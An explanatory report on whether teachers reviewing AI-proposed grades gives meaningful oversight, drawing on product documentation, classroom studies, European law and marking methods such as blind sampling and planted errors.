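# Whether teacher review of AI-proposed grades remains meaningful oversight

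## What does reviewing an AI-proposed grade involve, and when does it count as oversight?

An AI-proposed grade is a mark, with or without comments, that an AI system drafts and a teacher must approve, change or reject. Machines have scored school tests since the 1940s, when IBM introduced test-scoring equipment. Tian, Liu and colleagues recount in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) that automated grading dealt mainly with multiple-choice questions and struggled with essays. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take a free-form answer and a marking scheme and return a score with written reasons. Several learning platforms and publishers have built these models into the software teachers already use to collect student work.

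*Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?* (Schwartz, 2025) reported a survey from autumn 2024 in which about a third of teachers used AI tools at all. Of those, 13 percent used them to grade low-stakes assignments and 3 percent to grade high-stakes ones. Makers of grading tools commonly tell schools that the teacher has the final say. How much that protects a student depends on what the teacher does between seeing the proposed grade and approving it.

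### One essay, from rubric to returned grade

In an invented example, a ninth-grader hands in an essay arguing that school should start later in the morning. His teacher has attached a rubric that gives up to four points each for claim, evidence, organisation and grammar. The school uses the learning platform Canvas, and the steps here follow Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader*. The teacher opens the essay in the grading screen and clicks "Auto-Evaluate". A rating and a comment appear for each criterion. The ratings are 3, 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 12 out of 16. She can change any rating, rewrite any comment, or clear everything and start again. Then she clicks "Submit Assessment", and the student sees a label with his grade saying that the evaluation was AI-assisted.

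Instructure tells teachers that they must review and approve every score and comment before submitting, but a teacher could make the same clicks without reading the essay. Instructure also says its grading tool does not verify factual claims or judge the credibility of cited sources, so the tool could propose four out of four for evidence even if the student made up a statistic. That score would look normal on the screen, and only a teacher who read the paragraph and doubted the statistic would lower it.

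Other mistakes are easier to spot. In a Washington State pilot run by Tian and colleagues, 19 teachers tried the grading tool on the Colleague AI platform. A marine biology teacher found that the tool had scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although she had set the maximum at 10. An engineering teacher reported deductions for things not in the rubric. A teacher can see a wrong maximum at a glance, but has to compare the comment with the rubric to catch an invented deduction, and read the essay itself to catch an undeserved score for evidence.

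### How the products differ

In Canvas and the testing platform Pear Assessment, the AI judges the work before the teacher does. According to GoGuardian's *Use AI Rubric Grading in Pear Assessment*, the software scores an essay as soon as the student submits it, so the teacher begins with a score already in place. Some teachers reverse the order. Jen Roberts, a San Diego English teacher whom Schwartz interviewed, reads a practice paragraph and settles on a score, often from 1 to 4, before she asks the AI for its own. She mostly wants the software's comments, since writing feedback takes her far longer than choosing a score.

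The University of Zurich's software has graders mark answers before the AI checks their marks. As the university's *Grading Platform* describes, the AI highlights passages that may bear on a rubric item and places similar answers next to each other, but graders never see an AI score. Once they have finished, the system flags marks that seem inconsistent with its groupings, and a person reviews them.

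In *Double Marker*, a system that the British assessment company No More Marking uses for practice exams in English, an AI ranks all the scripts by overall quality. Teachers mark only a sample, about six or seven scripts each, without seeing the AI's marks, and the company then adjusts the AI's scale to fit theirs. When a teacher and the AI differ widely on a script, the platform flags it, and a senior marker can override the AI. Teachers therefore control the standard for the whole year group, although no teacher marks most pupils' work.

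Two well-known tools do not propose a mark. Google's *Educators can now get help drafting personalized guidance on written assignments* (2026) announced a Google Classroom feature that drafts comments for the teacher to edit. Gradescope, a grading platform, groups short answers that appear identical. Its *AI-assisted grading and answer groups* explains that the instructor confirms each group and then marks it as one. The instructor decides the mark, but if she misses a misplaced answer when confirming a group, that answer receives the group's mark.

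How much a single approval covers also varies. The tool in Catalyst Education's *AI-Assisted Grading* suggests whether the student has met each criterion, and leaves the decision to the grader when it cannot reach one with confidence. In Benchmark Education's *AI Grading Assistant*, the teacher must accept or override the score for every question before the results go into reports. Overriding a score prompts her for an optional justification, while accepting it does not, so disagreeing takes slightly more work than agreeing. Canvas takes one submission per script. Kira, another learning platform, lets a teacher run the AI on several students in parallel and then release all the grades for an assignment at once, and it has announced a button for AI-grading a whole class.

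Most of these products hold back grades until the teacher acts. Pear Assessment hides the AI's score until the teacher ticks a box labelled "Feedback Is Reviewed" and saves. By ticking the box, she attests that she has looked. Colleague AI lets teachers choose whether students see the AI's feedback immediately, which the company recommends for practice work, or only once the teacher has finalised the grade. The company's advice on how much to check is inconsistent. According to its guide, teachers review every score and comment, but the guide's FAQ describes double-checking "a few responses" before sending feedback as good practice.

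A tool can also return grades without any action from the teacher, as one built by Steven Swanson, who teaches engineering, could. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes a student who thanked him for an encouraging comment that the tool had written and he had never seen. The comment was accurate and had moved the student to redo the work, but Swanson still removed the feature in April 2026. He replaced it with a dashboard where he can edit, reject or return the AI's drafts in one pass. He argues that review must mean checking the student's work against the rubric and taking responsibility for the result. The dashboard lets him do this, but an approval given in one pass looks the same whether or not he has checked the work.

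### Terms for what can go right and wrong

Say an AI marks 30 essays and gets six wrong. The teacher changes four marks. She corrects three wrong ones, but the fourth change makes a right mark wrong, which is called a *false override*. Her *acceptance rate*, the share of proposals she leaves unchanged, is 26 out of 30, or 87 percent. Her *detection rate*, the share of wrong AI marks that she corrects, is three out of six, or 50 percent. *Rubber-stamping* means approving proposals without examining the student's work closely enough to notice an error. It can produce the same high acceptance rate as careful reading of accurate marks.

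These calculations assume that somebody knows which marks are wrong, but essays have no answer key. Researchers can compare the outcome of a review with a *blind mark*, given by someone who has not seen the AI's proposal. Universities use the same idea to check human examiners. LSE's *Marking and moderation* sets double-blind marking, in which two examiners mark without seeing each other's marks, as the default for work that counts towards a degree. Blind markers can also make mistakes. The alternative is a *planted error*, a proposal that researchers deliberately make wrong to test whether reviewers notice.

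Two biases can keep a teacher from correcting a proposed grade. *Anchoring* is the tendency for a number someone has already seen to shift their own estimate toward it. A teacher who would have given an essay 11 out of 16 sees a proposed 14, reads the essay in good faith, and settles on 13. She might have done the same if a colleague had proposed the 14. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the AI gives an essay full marks for evidence, and the teacher notices that the essay cites none but lets the score stand because she assumes the software detected something she missed.

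Anchoring and deference to a machine call for different remedies. Hiding the number until the teacher has marked the essay removes the anchor. Telling her that the number came from a colleague would leave the anchor in place and remove only her reason to defer to a machine. Researchers can measure this deference separately as a *label effect*, which is how much a reviewer's response changes when the same mark is attributed to an AI rather than a person.

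### When review is more than a formality

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight as "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. If the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS treats the process as equivalent to an automated one. Applied to grading, the test is whether the teacher's review improves the grades, and her signature on a grade is little evidence that it does.

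A teacher's review counts as oversight only if she reads the work. If she reads only the AI's summary, she can check whether the comment fits the score, but not whether either fits the essay. Ofqual (2026), the exams regulator in England, says that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks breaks its rules, which require human judgement. NCFE, an awarding body for vocational qualifications, tells its assessors to review all submissions in full, and acknowledges more openly than most vendors that this may use up some of the time the AI saves.

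The teacher must also know the subject and the rubric well enough to judge what she reads. Even an expert will miss some errors when reviewing scripts one at a time. Schwartz describes a test in which two researchers at ETS, an American testing organisation, gave ChatGPT more than 13,000 essays that expert raters had already scored from 1 to 6. On average, ChatGPT's marks were 0.9 of a point lower than the experts' for white, Black and Hispanic students, and 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. A good teacher might well notice that a mark is almost a point too low, but she is unlikely to notice the 0.2-point difference between groups from a single essay, because it appears only in the averages.

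Having enough time to review is the condition that conflicts most with the reason for buying the tool, which is to save time. Swanson began building his own tool after two days of field trips left him with roughly 450 ungraded assignments. Reading them all would take fifteen hours, even at two minutes each.

Classroom teachers usually have the authority to change a proposed mark, since the tools that propose a score let them edit it. The EDPS describes a case from national exams where an external advisory group lacked such authority. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS also warns that people with formal authority to override a system may hold back because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to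 have been right.

The last condition is that the reviewer does change the mark when it is wrong, which the other conditions only make possible. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment aid for EU institutions, lists similar conditions: qualified staff, realistic time limits, an explicit right to override, and a measured error detection rate. Frequent correction, however, suggests a problem with the system. The EDPS advises against using a system that needs constant human intervention to work properly until it has been fixed.

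### What European law asks

European data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under guidance on the rule, an organisation cannot avoid it by having an employee routinely pass on the machine's output. The human involvement must be meaningful, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A mark on weekly homework probably isn't significant enough for the restriction to apply, but a mark that decides a university place may well be.

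The EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The Commission's examples for education include systems that propose grades for work counting towards a final evaluation. It notes that these systems affect students' final results, which suggests they are high-risk. A tool that only looks for anomalies in marks instructors have already given can be exempt. For high-risk uses in education, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

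A provider can meet the wording on override with an edit button and the wording on automation bias with a warning, but neither ensures that a teacher notices when a particular mark is wrong. Swanson reports that his tool has occasionally taken points off for work it failed to detect, usually because the handwriting was faint or part of the page was outside the screenshot. He does not say whether he had approved those marks or they had gone out under the old automatic return. Either way, he could have changed them at any time, but he learned of the mistakes from students. A student whose mark is too high does not have the same reason to come forward.

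## How often do teachers change the marks and comments that AI proposes?

In usage records published by researchers and vendors, teachers leave between 63 and 89 percent of AI proposals unchanged. The low figure is a vendor's count of suggested grades in schools, and the high one comes from teaching assistants in a university economics course. Marks and comments need to be considered separately because a teacher may shorten a comment without disputing the mark, and on some platforms the teacher sets the mark before the AI writes anything.

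### Changes to marks

The most detailed record of changed marks comes from a randomised trial at the University of Michigan, reported in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants. The assistants had all earned an A or A+ in the course and taken a semester of training in giving feedback. They used FeedbackWriter, which the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

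The course rubric has about 35 items per essay, each of which the student either meets or misses. One item requires the student to identify almond milk and oat milk as substitutes in consumption. For each item, FeedbackWriter highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the student has met it, and drafts a comment. An assistant who disagrees with the judgement clicks a checkbox to reverse it. The software leaves the score blank for the assistant to fill in using the judgements.

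Each student wrote a first and a final draft of two assignments. For the first assignment, the researchers randomly chose some assistants to work with the AI's suggestions, while the others used a matching screen without them. The groups swapped for the second assignment. Across the 703 essays in the AI condition, the assistants approved 88.7 percent of the AI's judgements (21,523) and corrected the other 2,747. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) gives the split as 88 and 12 percent, and treats the corrections as a sign of how much human oversight matters.

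The published counts are not fully consistent. The total of 2,747 corrected judgements works out to 3.9 per essay, but Lu and colleagues also report that assistants reversed an average of 2.83 per essay, or about 1,990 across 703 essays. Repeated clicks on the same item cannot explain the gap, because they would produce more reversals than corrected judgements, and there are fewer. Assistants changed about 8 percent of judgements by the lower count and 11 percent by the higher, so they left roughly nine out of ten unchanged either way.

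Assistants reversed between four and five of the AI's judgements per essay on the first assignment, or about 13 percent, but fewer than one per essay on the second, or about 2 percent. Growing trust in the tool is unlikely to explain the drop, since the assistants who used it for the second assignment had worked without it on the first. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubrics, which led the AI to make fewer mistakes. One item, for example, had asked students to point out why a public good has free-riders, and the revised wording explained that free-riders benefit from a good without paying for it. The reviewers were also different, which may explain part of the drop.

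The logs do not record which of the AI's judgements were wrong. However, an expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 of the course's essays by hand, and a scorer that used the same procedure as FeedbackWriter matched the expert on 84.6 percent of 2,100 judgements. If the AI was wrong equally often on the essays the assistants reviewed, about 15 percent of its judgements on them were wrong. The assistants changed at most 11 percent, so they would have missed some errors even if every change they made was right. But the expert may have applied the rubric differently from the assistants, and Lu and colleagues do not match the expert's verdicts to the assistants' changes, so these figures do not show what share of the AI's errors the assistants caught.

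Lu and colleagues also cite the 88.7 percent agreement as evidence that the AI scores essays well. This is weak evidence, because the assistants could see the AI's judgement before they settled on their own. In interviews, the assistants said that they made up their own minds first and that the tool saved time, although their logged grading times did not fall. One preferred the AI to be too strict, explaining, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

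Schoolteachers seem to make changes more often, at least by one company's count. Agilix Labs (2026), which makes a grading assistant called BusyBee, announced in March that teachers who review an AI-suggested grade approve it without edits 63 percent of the time, up from 48 percent at launch a year earlier. The company says it measured the rise across 3 million graded submissions, far more than any academic study covers, but it published few details. BusyBee proposes a score and a comment together, and the company doesn't make clear whether rewording only the comment counts as editing the grade. If it does, teachers may be changing far fewer than 37 percent of the marks.

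Agilix interprets the rise as a sign of growing trust. Its president, Brad Marshall, said the company took the figure as a signal to "push further", and BusyBee now also processes diagrams and photographs. But acceptance could also have risen because the AI's marks improved, because sceptical teachers stopped using the tool, or because the remaining teachers read less closely. Agilix gave no error rate that would help separate these explanations.

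Tian and colleagues report that in the Washington State pilot of Colleague AI, the AI graded 92.2 percent of the submitted work in the median case. They don't report how many of those scores teachers then changed, so the figure is not an acceptance rate. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), which appears to describe the same pilot, notes that students could also start the AI grading if their teacher allowed it, so the figure may include some grading that students started.

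The pilot surveyed teachers for their opinions, and 13 of the 19 responded. After weighting the answers so that each teacher counted equally, Tian and colleagues found that 18 percent called the AI's feedback incorrect or misleading and another 24 percent called it vague or unhelpful. In discussions and interviews, teachers trusted the scores less than the comments. The AI had scored the marine biology teacher's students out of different totals, but the teacher still found its comments fairly accurate. An English teacher's students asked her why such positive feedback came with a low score. These complaints give teachers a reason to change scores, but the pilot did not measure how often they did so.

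### Changes to comments

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 comments handled by 117 teachers on Tutoria, a feedback platform used in Brazil. Students had written short answers in subjects such as high-school chemistry and introductory computer science. A teacher first tagged an answer, or parts of it, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The software then passed that tag to a language model, which drafted a matching comment. The teacher could send the draft, edit it or write her own.

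Teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts (77.8 percent) unchanged. Counting exact duplicates only once gives nearly the same rate, 79 percent. Because teachers had already judged the answers, sending a draft unchanged usually meant accepting the AI's wording of their own verdict. The rate therefore doesn't show how often they would correct a wrong mark.

Some teachers edited far more than others. Sixty of the 117 teachers changed at least one comment. A quarter of all the teachers changed more than a third of their comments, and the top tenth changed about two thirds. Borchers and colleagues write in their discussion that more than half of the teachers never edited, but their own count is 57 of 117, or 49 percent.

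Many of those 57 may have reviewed too few comments to show a habit. Teachers reviewed 11.5 comments on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few teachers reviewed very many and most reviewed far fewer than the average. A teacher who edits 22 percent of comments, the overall rate, has a 47 percent chance of editing none if she reviews only three. The figure of 57 therefore overstates how many teachers would still edit none if they reviewed more comments. The overall acceptance rate has a different weakness, because it largely reflects the few teachers who reviewed the most comments.

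When teachers edited a comment, they mostly shortened it. Edited drafts went from 48 words to 41 on average, and their meaning usually stayed close to the original. Teachers were more likely to edit longer drafts that explained a point or suggested a strategy. These made up 60 percent of the edited messages but only 42 percent of the unedited ones.

A few edits went further. One teacher replaced a message congratulating the student with a remark that the answer was generic and incomplete. Another kept the statement that the answer was correct but replaced the encouragement after it with a warning about possible plagiarism. These edits would look the same as a trimmed sentence in a log that records only whether a teacher edited a comment.

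Borchers and colleagues also tested whether a draft's wording could predict if a teacher would edit it. Given one edited and one unedited draft, their best model rated the edited one more likely to be changed about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, though the margin of error was wide. Much of the decision must depend on information the model did not have, such as the student's answer or the teacher's habits. Borchers and colleagues caution that teachers who leave a comment unchanged do not necessarily agree with it, since they may have been short of time or thought the edit not worth the effort.

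An earlier experiment suggests the same, but it may not be independent evidence. *Empowering Instructors with AI* (Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI feedback platform with 65 higher-education instructors and reported that they could give more detailed, personalised feedback in less time. Borchers and colleagues cite it for the observation that teachers often forward AI comments with little or no change. Four of the five researchers on the Tutoria paper also worked on the earlier one, and the Tutoria data include logs from previous controlled studies, so the two papers may partly describe the same comments.

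In the Michigan trial, the comment boxes started empty, so assistants had to choose a comment before they could send it. Beside each AI draft, FeedbackWriter could offer a stock comment that instructors had used in earlier semesters. Lu and colleagues counted 3,141 uses of AI drafts and 1,348 of stock comments. Assistants modified 806 of these comments, or about 18 percent. That figure combines edits to AI drafts and stock comments, but even if all 806 were AI drafts, assistants would have left unchanged about three quarters of the AI drafts they used.

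However, FeedbackWriter also drafted a comment for each of nearly 25,000 rubric items, and the assistants used only 13 percent of them. Many of the unused comments would have praised students for items they had already met. The AI's judgements stood unless an assistant changed them, but students saw a comment only if an assistant used it. The same assistants could therefore accept almost 90 percent of the AI's judgements on the same essays while using so few of its comments. Anyone comparing acceptance rates across products needs to know what each one does with suggestions the teacher ignores.

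The Michigan assistants also edited differently from the Tutoria teachers. The researchers had instructed the AI not to give away answers, so assistants often added hints or pointed to the sentence that needed work. When one student wrote "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption", the assistant kept the AI's question and added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" But on checklist items, such as listing four types of market failure, assistants shortened the comments.

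*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) examines a university machine-learning course in which commenting on answers was optional for teaching assistants. Eleven assistants marked 2,828 answers on Gradescope in autumn 2025. They gave each answer a mark and then clicked "Done Grading". For a randomly chosen half of the answers, an AI-drafted comment then appeared, which the assistant could use, edit or ignore.

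Teaching assistants saw 1,410 AI-drafted comments on student answers and commented on 458 of those answers. They used the draft, edited or unedited, in 54 percent of their comments, or about 250. This share rose from 60 percent on the first homework to 78 percent on the second, then fell to 43 and 34 percent on the next two. Proofreading the drafts took effort, and one assistant stopped reading them towards the end of the semester to get the marking done.

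Mahinpei and colleagues count unchanged and edited drafts together in their usage figure, so it doesn't show how often assistants accepted drafts unchanged. They also compare each draft's text with the final comment. The average similarity was 0.60, where 1 means identical wording, and they conclude that assistants adapted the drafts instead of copying them. But that average includes comments for which the assistant reported not using the draft. If the similarity for those comments was only 0.2, for example, assistants must have copied the drafts they did use almost word for word.

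The study also complicates Agilix's reading of acceptance as trust, because the group that used the drafts more often rated them less useful. Graduate assistants used the draft in 82 percent of their comments and rated the drafts 2.79 out of 5 for usefulness, while undergraduate assistants used it in 41 percent and rated them 3.25. There were only 11 assistants, each marking different questions, so the gap may reflect the questions as much as the people.

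In 3.9 percent of cases, about 55 answers, assistants said they would have given a lower mark after reading the AI's draft. Several described going back to an answer and finding an error they had missed. Here the AI was checking a person's mark, whereas in most grading products a person checks the AI's. The survey recorded what assistants said they would have done, so it does not show how many marks they lowered.

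### What students gained

Students in the Michigan trial improved their essays more when their assistants had AI suggestions. Their average score rose from 47 percent on the first draft to 69 percent on the final one, compared with a rise from 50 to 67 percent for students whose assistants worked alone. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues put the benefit at 5 percentage points, or about two more rubric items met. They report an effect size of 0.50, roughly equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. Students in the AI group also received longer feedback, an average of 286 words instead of 157.

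An AI produced those essay scores, using the same procedure that FeedbackWriter uses to judge rubric items. Lu and colleagues chose AI scores partly because marking varied too much between assistants. But students who followed FeedbackWriter's comments were revising towards the standard that the AI then used to score them, which may have made the improvement look larger than it was.

After the final draft, students took a test that people graded by hand without knowing who had received AI-assisted feedback. Students who had received it averaged 59 percent and the others averaged 56 percent, a difference that was not significant. Lu and colleagues suggest that a single revision gave students too little practice with each idea to affect their test scores.

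In the machine-learning course, AI drafts mainly increased the number of comments. Assistants were 10.8 percentage points more likely to comment when they saw a draft, and spent about 10 seconds longer per answer at the commenting stage. Students rated the comments almost equally useful, at 3.48 out of 5 with drafts and 3.47 without. Mahinpei and colleagues asked three course experts to compare pairs of comments without knowing which was AI-assisted. The experts preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 of 105 pairs, mostly because it was more specific, and the unassisted comment in 4.

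Both trials measured what AI added to an assistant's work by comparing an assistant using AI with an assistant working alone. Neither had a group of students who received the AI's comments without human review, so the trials don't show what the assistant's review added.

### Acceptance rates compared

| Record | Who reviewed | What they reviewed | Share unchanged | Were errors independently known? |
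|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, judgements | 11 teaching assistants in economics | AI judgements on about 35 rubric items per essay, 703 essays | 88.7%, or about 92% using the per-essay average | No; an expert separately checked 60 essays |
| Agilix Labs | Schoolteachers using BusyBee | AI-suggested grades with comments | 63%, up from 48% a year earlier | No |
| Tian and colleagues | 19 teachers in Washington State | AI scores and comments on school assessments | Not reported | No |
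| Borchers and colleagues | 117 teachers using Tutoria | 1,349 AI comments, drafted after the teacher had tagged the answer | 77.8% | No |
| Lu and colleagues, comments | The same 11 assistants | 4,489 uses of AI drafts and stock comments | About 82% of those used | No |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | 11 teaching assistants in machine learning | 1,410 AI comments, shown after marking | No separate figure; assistants used drafts, edited or not, in 54% of comments | No |

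## How can careful review be told apart from approval without reading?

The published acceptance rates can't show whether a teacher read every essay or none, because nobody recorded which of the AI-proposed grades that teachers reviewed were wrong.

### One acceptance rate, three outcomes

Let *e* be the share of AI marks that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of right marks that the teacher falsely overrides. She leaves a mark unchanged either because it is wrong and she misses the error, or because it is right and she lets it stand. This gives:

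acceptance rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)

After her review, the wrong marks are the errors she missed plus the right marks she spoiled. If her corrections are themselves right, then:

share still wrong = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Both formulas include e(1 − d), so each error the teacher misses raises the acceptance rate and the final error rate by the same amount. In each of the three invented cases below, the teacher accepts 900 of 1,000 proposed grades.

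| Case | Wrong AI marks | Wrong marks corrected | Right marks spoiled | Accepted | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful teacher | 100 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Inaccurate AI, teacher catches a third of the errors | 300 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 200 |
| Accurate AI, teacher changes only right marks | 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 200 |

The careful teacher returns 1,000 correct grades. The teacher with the inaccurate AI makes as many good corrections, but 200 of her students still get a wrong grade. The teacher who changes only grades that were already correct doubles the number of errors, so her students would have been better off if she had approved every grade without reading.

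An acceptance rate is more informative when the AI's error rate is also known. A teacher cannot correct more errors than the number of marks she changes, so her detection rate is at most the share of marks she changes divided by the AI's error rate. If she changes 10 percent of marks and 30 percent are wrong, she has caught at most a third of the errors. In the Michigan trial, the assistants changed at most 11 percent of judgements and perhaps 15 percent were wrong, so they caught no more than about three quarters of the errors. They could have caught far fewer, because they may have changed some judgements that were correct.

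The formulas treat every mark as either right or wrong, but an essay mark can be slightly off. A teacher who raises a 9 to a 10 when the essay deserved a 12 has noticed a problem but still given a wrong mark. Anyone applying the formulas to essays must choose a tolerance, such as one point, and count a change as a correction only if the new mark is within that distance of the deserved mark.

### Blind marks on a random sample

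A school might check the AI by comparing its scores with the teacher's final grades. If she saw the scores first, the comparison will overstate how well the two agree. For example, if the AI proposes 14 for an essay she would have given 11, and anchoring moves her grade to 13, the recorded gap is one point instead of three. If she approves the 14 without reading the essay, the gap is zero. Measured agreement can therefore improve because the teacher is reviewing less carefully.

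To avoid this problem, the school could draw 50 reviewed scripts at random and ask a second teacher to mark them blind, without seeing the AI's proposal or the approved grade. Comparing the AI's marks with the blind marks gives an estimate of *e*. Comparing the approved grades with both then shows how many of the AI's errors the first teacher corrected and how many correct marks she changed to wrong ones. The sample has to be random because rechecking only the scripts that the software flagged as uncertain would miss any errors in the scripts it didn't flag.

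A blind mark is still one person's judgement. *AI Grading* (2025), a blog post about using GPT-4o to mark written physics answers, reports that two human graders agreed in 70 to 75 percent of cases across three problems. The AI agreed with each of them about as often. If a school treated one grader's marks as correct, the other grader would appear wrong in 25 to 30 percent of cases.

Researchers sometimes report correlation instead of exact agreement, and it can look much better. In *LLM-as-a-Grader* (2025), GPT-4o's scores correlated at up to 0.98 with those of teaching assistants who had marked independently, but its quiz scores matched theirs exactly only 55 percent of the time. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so an AI that marked every student two points too low would still correlate perfectly with the right marks.

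The school can allow for disagreement between markers by comparing how far the AI's proposed grades and the teacher's approved grades are from the blind marks. If the proposals are on average 1.5 points away and the approved grades are 0.9 points away, the teacher's review has brought the grades closer to an independent judgement, which is good evidence that it improved them. If both are 1.5 points away, her changes did not bring the grades closer on average. An unusually strict blind marker would affect both distances. A second blind marker would show how much of the remaining gap is ordinary disagreement between teachers.

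The main weakness of a blind sample is that it contains few errors. If the AI is wrong on one script in ten, a sample of 50 scripts will include only about five wrong marks, too few to estimate what share of errors the teacher catches.

### Planted errors

A school can get more errors to test with by planting them. Exam boards in England monitor human examiners with a similar method, called seeding. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), senior examiners choose some student responses before marking starts and agree on the right mark for each. The board then mixes these seeds at random into the responses an examiner marks on screen, without telling her which they are. If her mark for a seed is very different from the agreed one, the board may stop her from marking until she has retrained, and may also check her earlier marking.

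Seeding does not put students' marks at risk. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains that the candidate receives the mark the senior examiners agreed, whatever mark the examiner gives. The examiner's mark is used only to monitor her, and she passes if it falls within a set tolerance. Tes, a British education magazine, adds that an examiner who fails too many seeds on a question may be stopped from marking it, and the board then re-marks her earlier work on that question. For longer essay questions, some boards instead send a random selection of answers to two examiners and compare their marks.

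Exam seeds test whether an examiner can mark, so she sees the response without a mark. To test a teacher's review of AI-proposed grades, a school would have to show her an incorrect one. It could take an essay that two colleagues agreed should get 11 out of 16, attach a proposed grade of 14 with a plausible comment, and include it in the work she reviews that week. The essay would have to come from one of her own students, because she would notice one from a student she doesn't teach. The student would receive the 11 whatever she decided.

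The school would also need to include essays whose proposed grades match the agreed marks. Otherwise, a teacher who lowered every proposed grade by three points without reading the essays would appear to catch every inflated grade. With the correct grades included, the school could see that she had changed those too.

The result also depends on which errors the school plants. If most of them are obvious, such as a wrong maximum score, the teacher's detection rate will be high even if she misses the errors she could find only by reading the essay. She may also read more carefully than usual if she knows the school is testing her.

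A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a teacher catches errors. Suppose a school plants 20 errors and the teacher catches 10. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 22 percentage points, so her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take nearly 100 planted errors. At two per assignment, even 20 errors would take ten assignments.

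Pooling several teachers' results would give a more precise average but might hide one teacher who reads nothing. A short test can be enough to identify her. WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, from the Welsh exam board, describes giving examiners eight seeds for each question. Eight planted errors are too few to show whether a teacher catches 40 percent of errors or 60 percent, but a teacher who normally catches half would miss all eight only about four times in 1,000. A teacher who misses all eight is probably not reading the essays, unless the errors were unusually subtle.

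### Time spent on each script

Grading software can record how long a teacher keeps each essay open. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word essay takes two minutes to read, so a class set of 30 takes an hour. If a teacher opened and approved all 30 in six minutes, she cannot have read them in that time. She may have read them on paper the night before, so the school should ask her before drawing a conclusion.

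A long time on the screen is much weaker evidence of careful review. The teacher may have left the essay open while doing something else, or spent two minutes rewriting a comment without checking the score. The unchanged grading times in the Michigan trial also don't show that assistants checked the AI's judgements, because they may have spent the time writing their longer comments.

Some marking records contain even less detail. *Quality of marking*, a guide to the data that exam boards submit to Ofqual, requires a date and time only for the first mark on a response. A single timestamp shows when an examiner entered a mark, but not how long she spent reading.

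### Student appeals

Appeals are easy for a school to collect, and students have a strong reason to look for mistakes in their own grades. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025) used appeals as one measure of grading errors in four US undergraduate courses in 2023/24. For each short-answer question, the instructor marked about ten randomly chosen answers, and GPT-4 marked the rest, using the instructor's marks and comments as examples. GPT-4 marked 88 percent of the 3,080 answers, which came from 271 students.

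Students could ask for a human to regrade any answer, and they did so for 1.41 percent of answers, or about 43. The request rate was 0.93 percentage points higher for answers marked by a person than for those marked by GPT-4. Heinrich and colleagues report that only one request had any real impact. In that case, someone had made a mistake when copying the AI's output to the course website.

These results suggest that GPT-4 rarely deducted so many points that students thought it worth complaining, but they do not show how often it was wrong. No student appealed a mark for being too high, so GPT-4 could have been too generous on 200 answers without changing the number of appeals. Students who received too few points also had a reason to stay silent, because a regrade could lower the mark further. Heinrich and colleagues add that students at the university rarely contest grades.

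The study included another check that did not depend on complaints. The instructor marked answers chosen at random, so the researchers could compare how closely human and AI marks followed students' results on other questions. They found no significant difference overall, although GPT-4's marks followed those results less closely than the instructor's in two courses and more closely in one. This check would detect an AI that gave marks almost at random, but not one that gave every student two extra points, because strong students would still outscore weak ones by the same amount.

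Appeals are least useful when an AI tends to be generous. *Can an AI-tool grade assignments in an introductory physics course?* (2023) found that GPT-4 generally gave more points than the author would have. It warned that relying on students to request regrades could inflate grades, since they would probably contest only low scores. It concluded that staff needed to check the marks before returning an exam. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported newer research finding the same tendency in tools such as ChatGPT. Other tests have found AI marks that were too low, so a school would need a blind sample to learn whether its own tool marks too high or too low.

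### Bias that appears only in totals

A teacher could catch every planted error and still approve grades that put one group of students at a disadvantage. In the 2024 ETS test, GPT-4o deducted about 0.2 points more, on average, from Asian American students than from white, Black and Hispanic students. Scores were whole numbers, so a gap of 0.2 points could appear only in averages, not in any single essay's score.

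An average difference of 0.2 could arise if one Asian American student in five lost one more point than students in the other groups. A teacher reviewing that student's essay would see a proposed 3 that could perhaps have been a 4. Two experienced teachers might disagree by a point on any essay, so she would have little reason to suspect a pattern.

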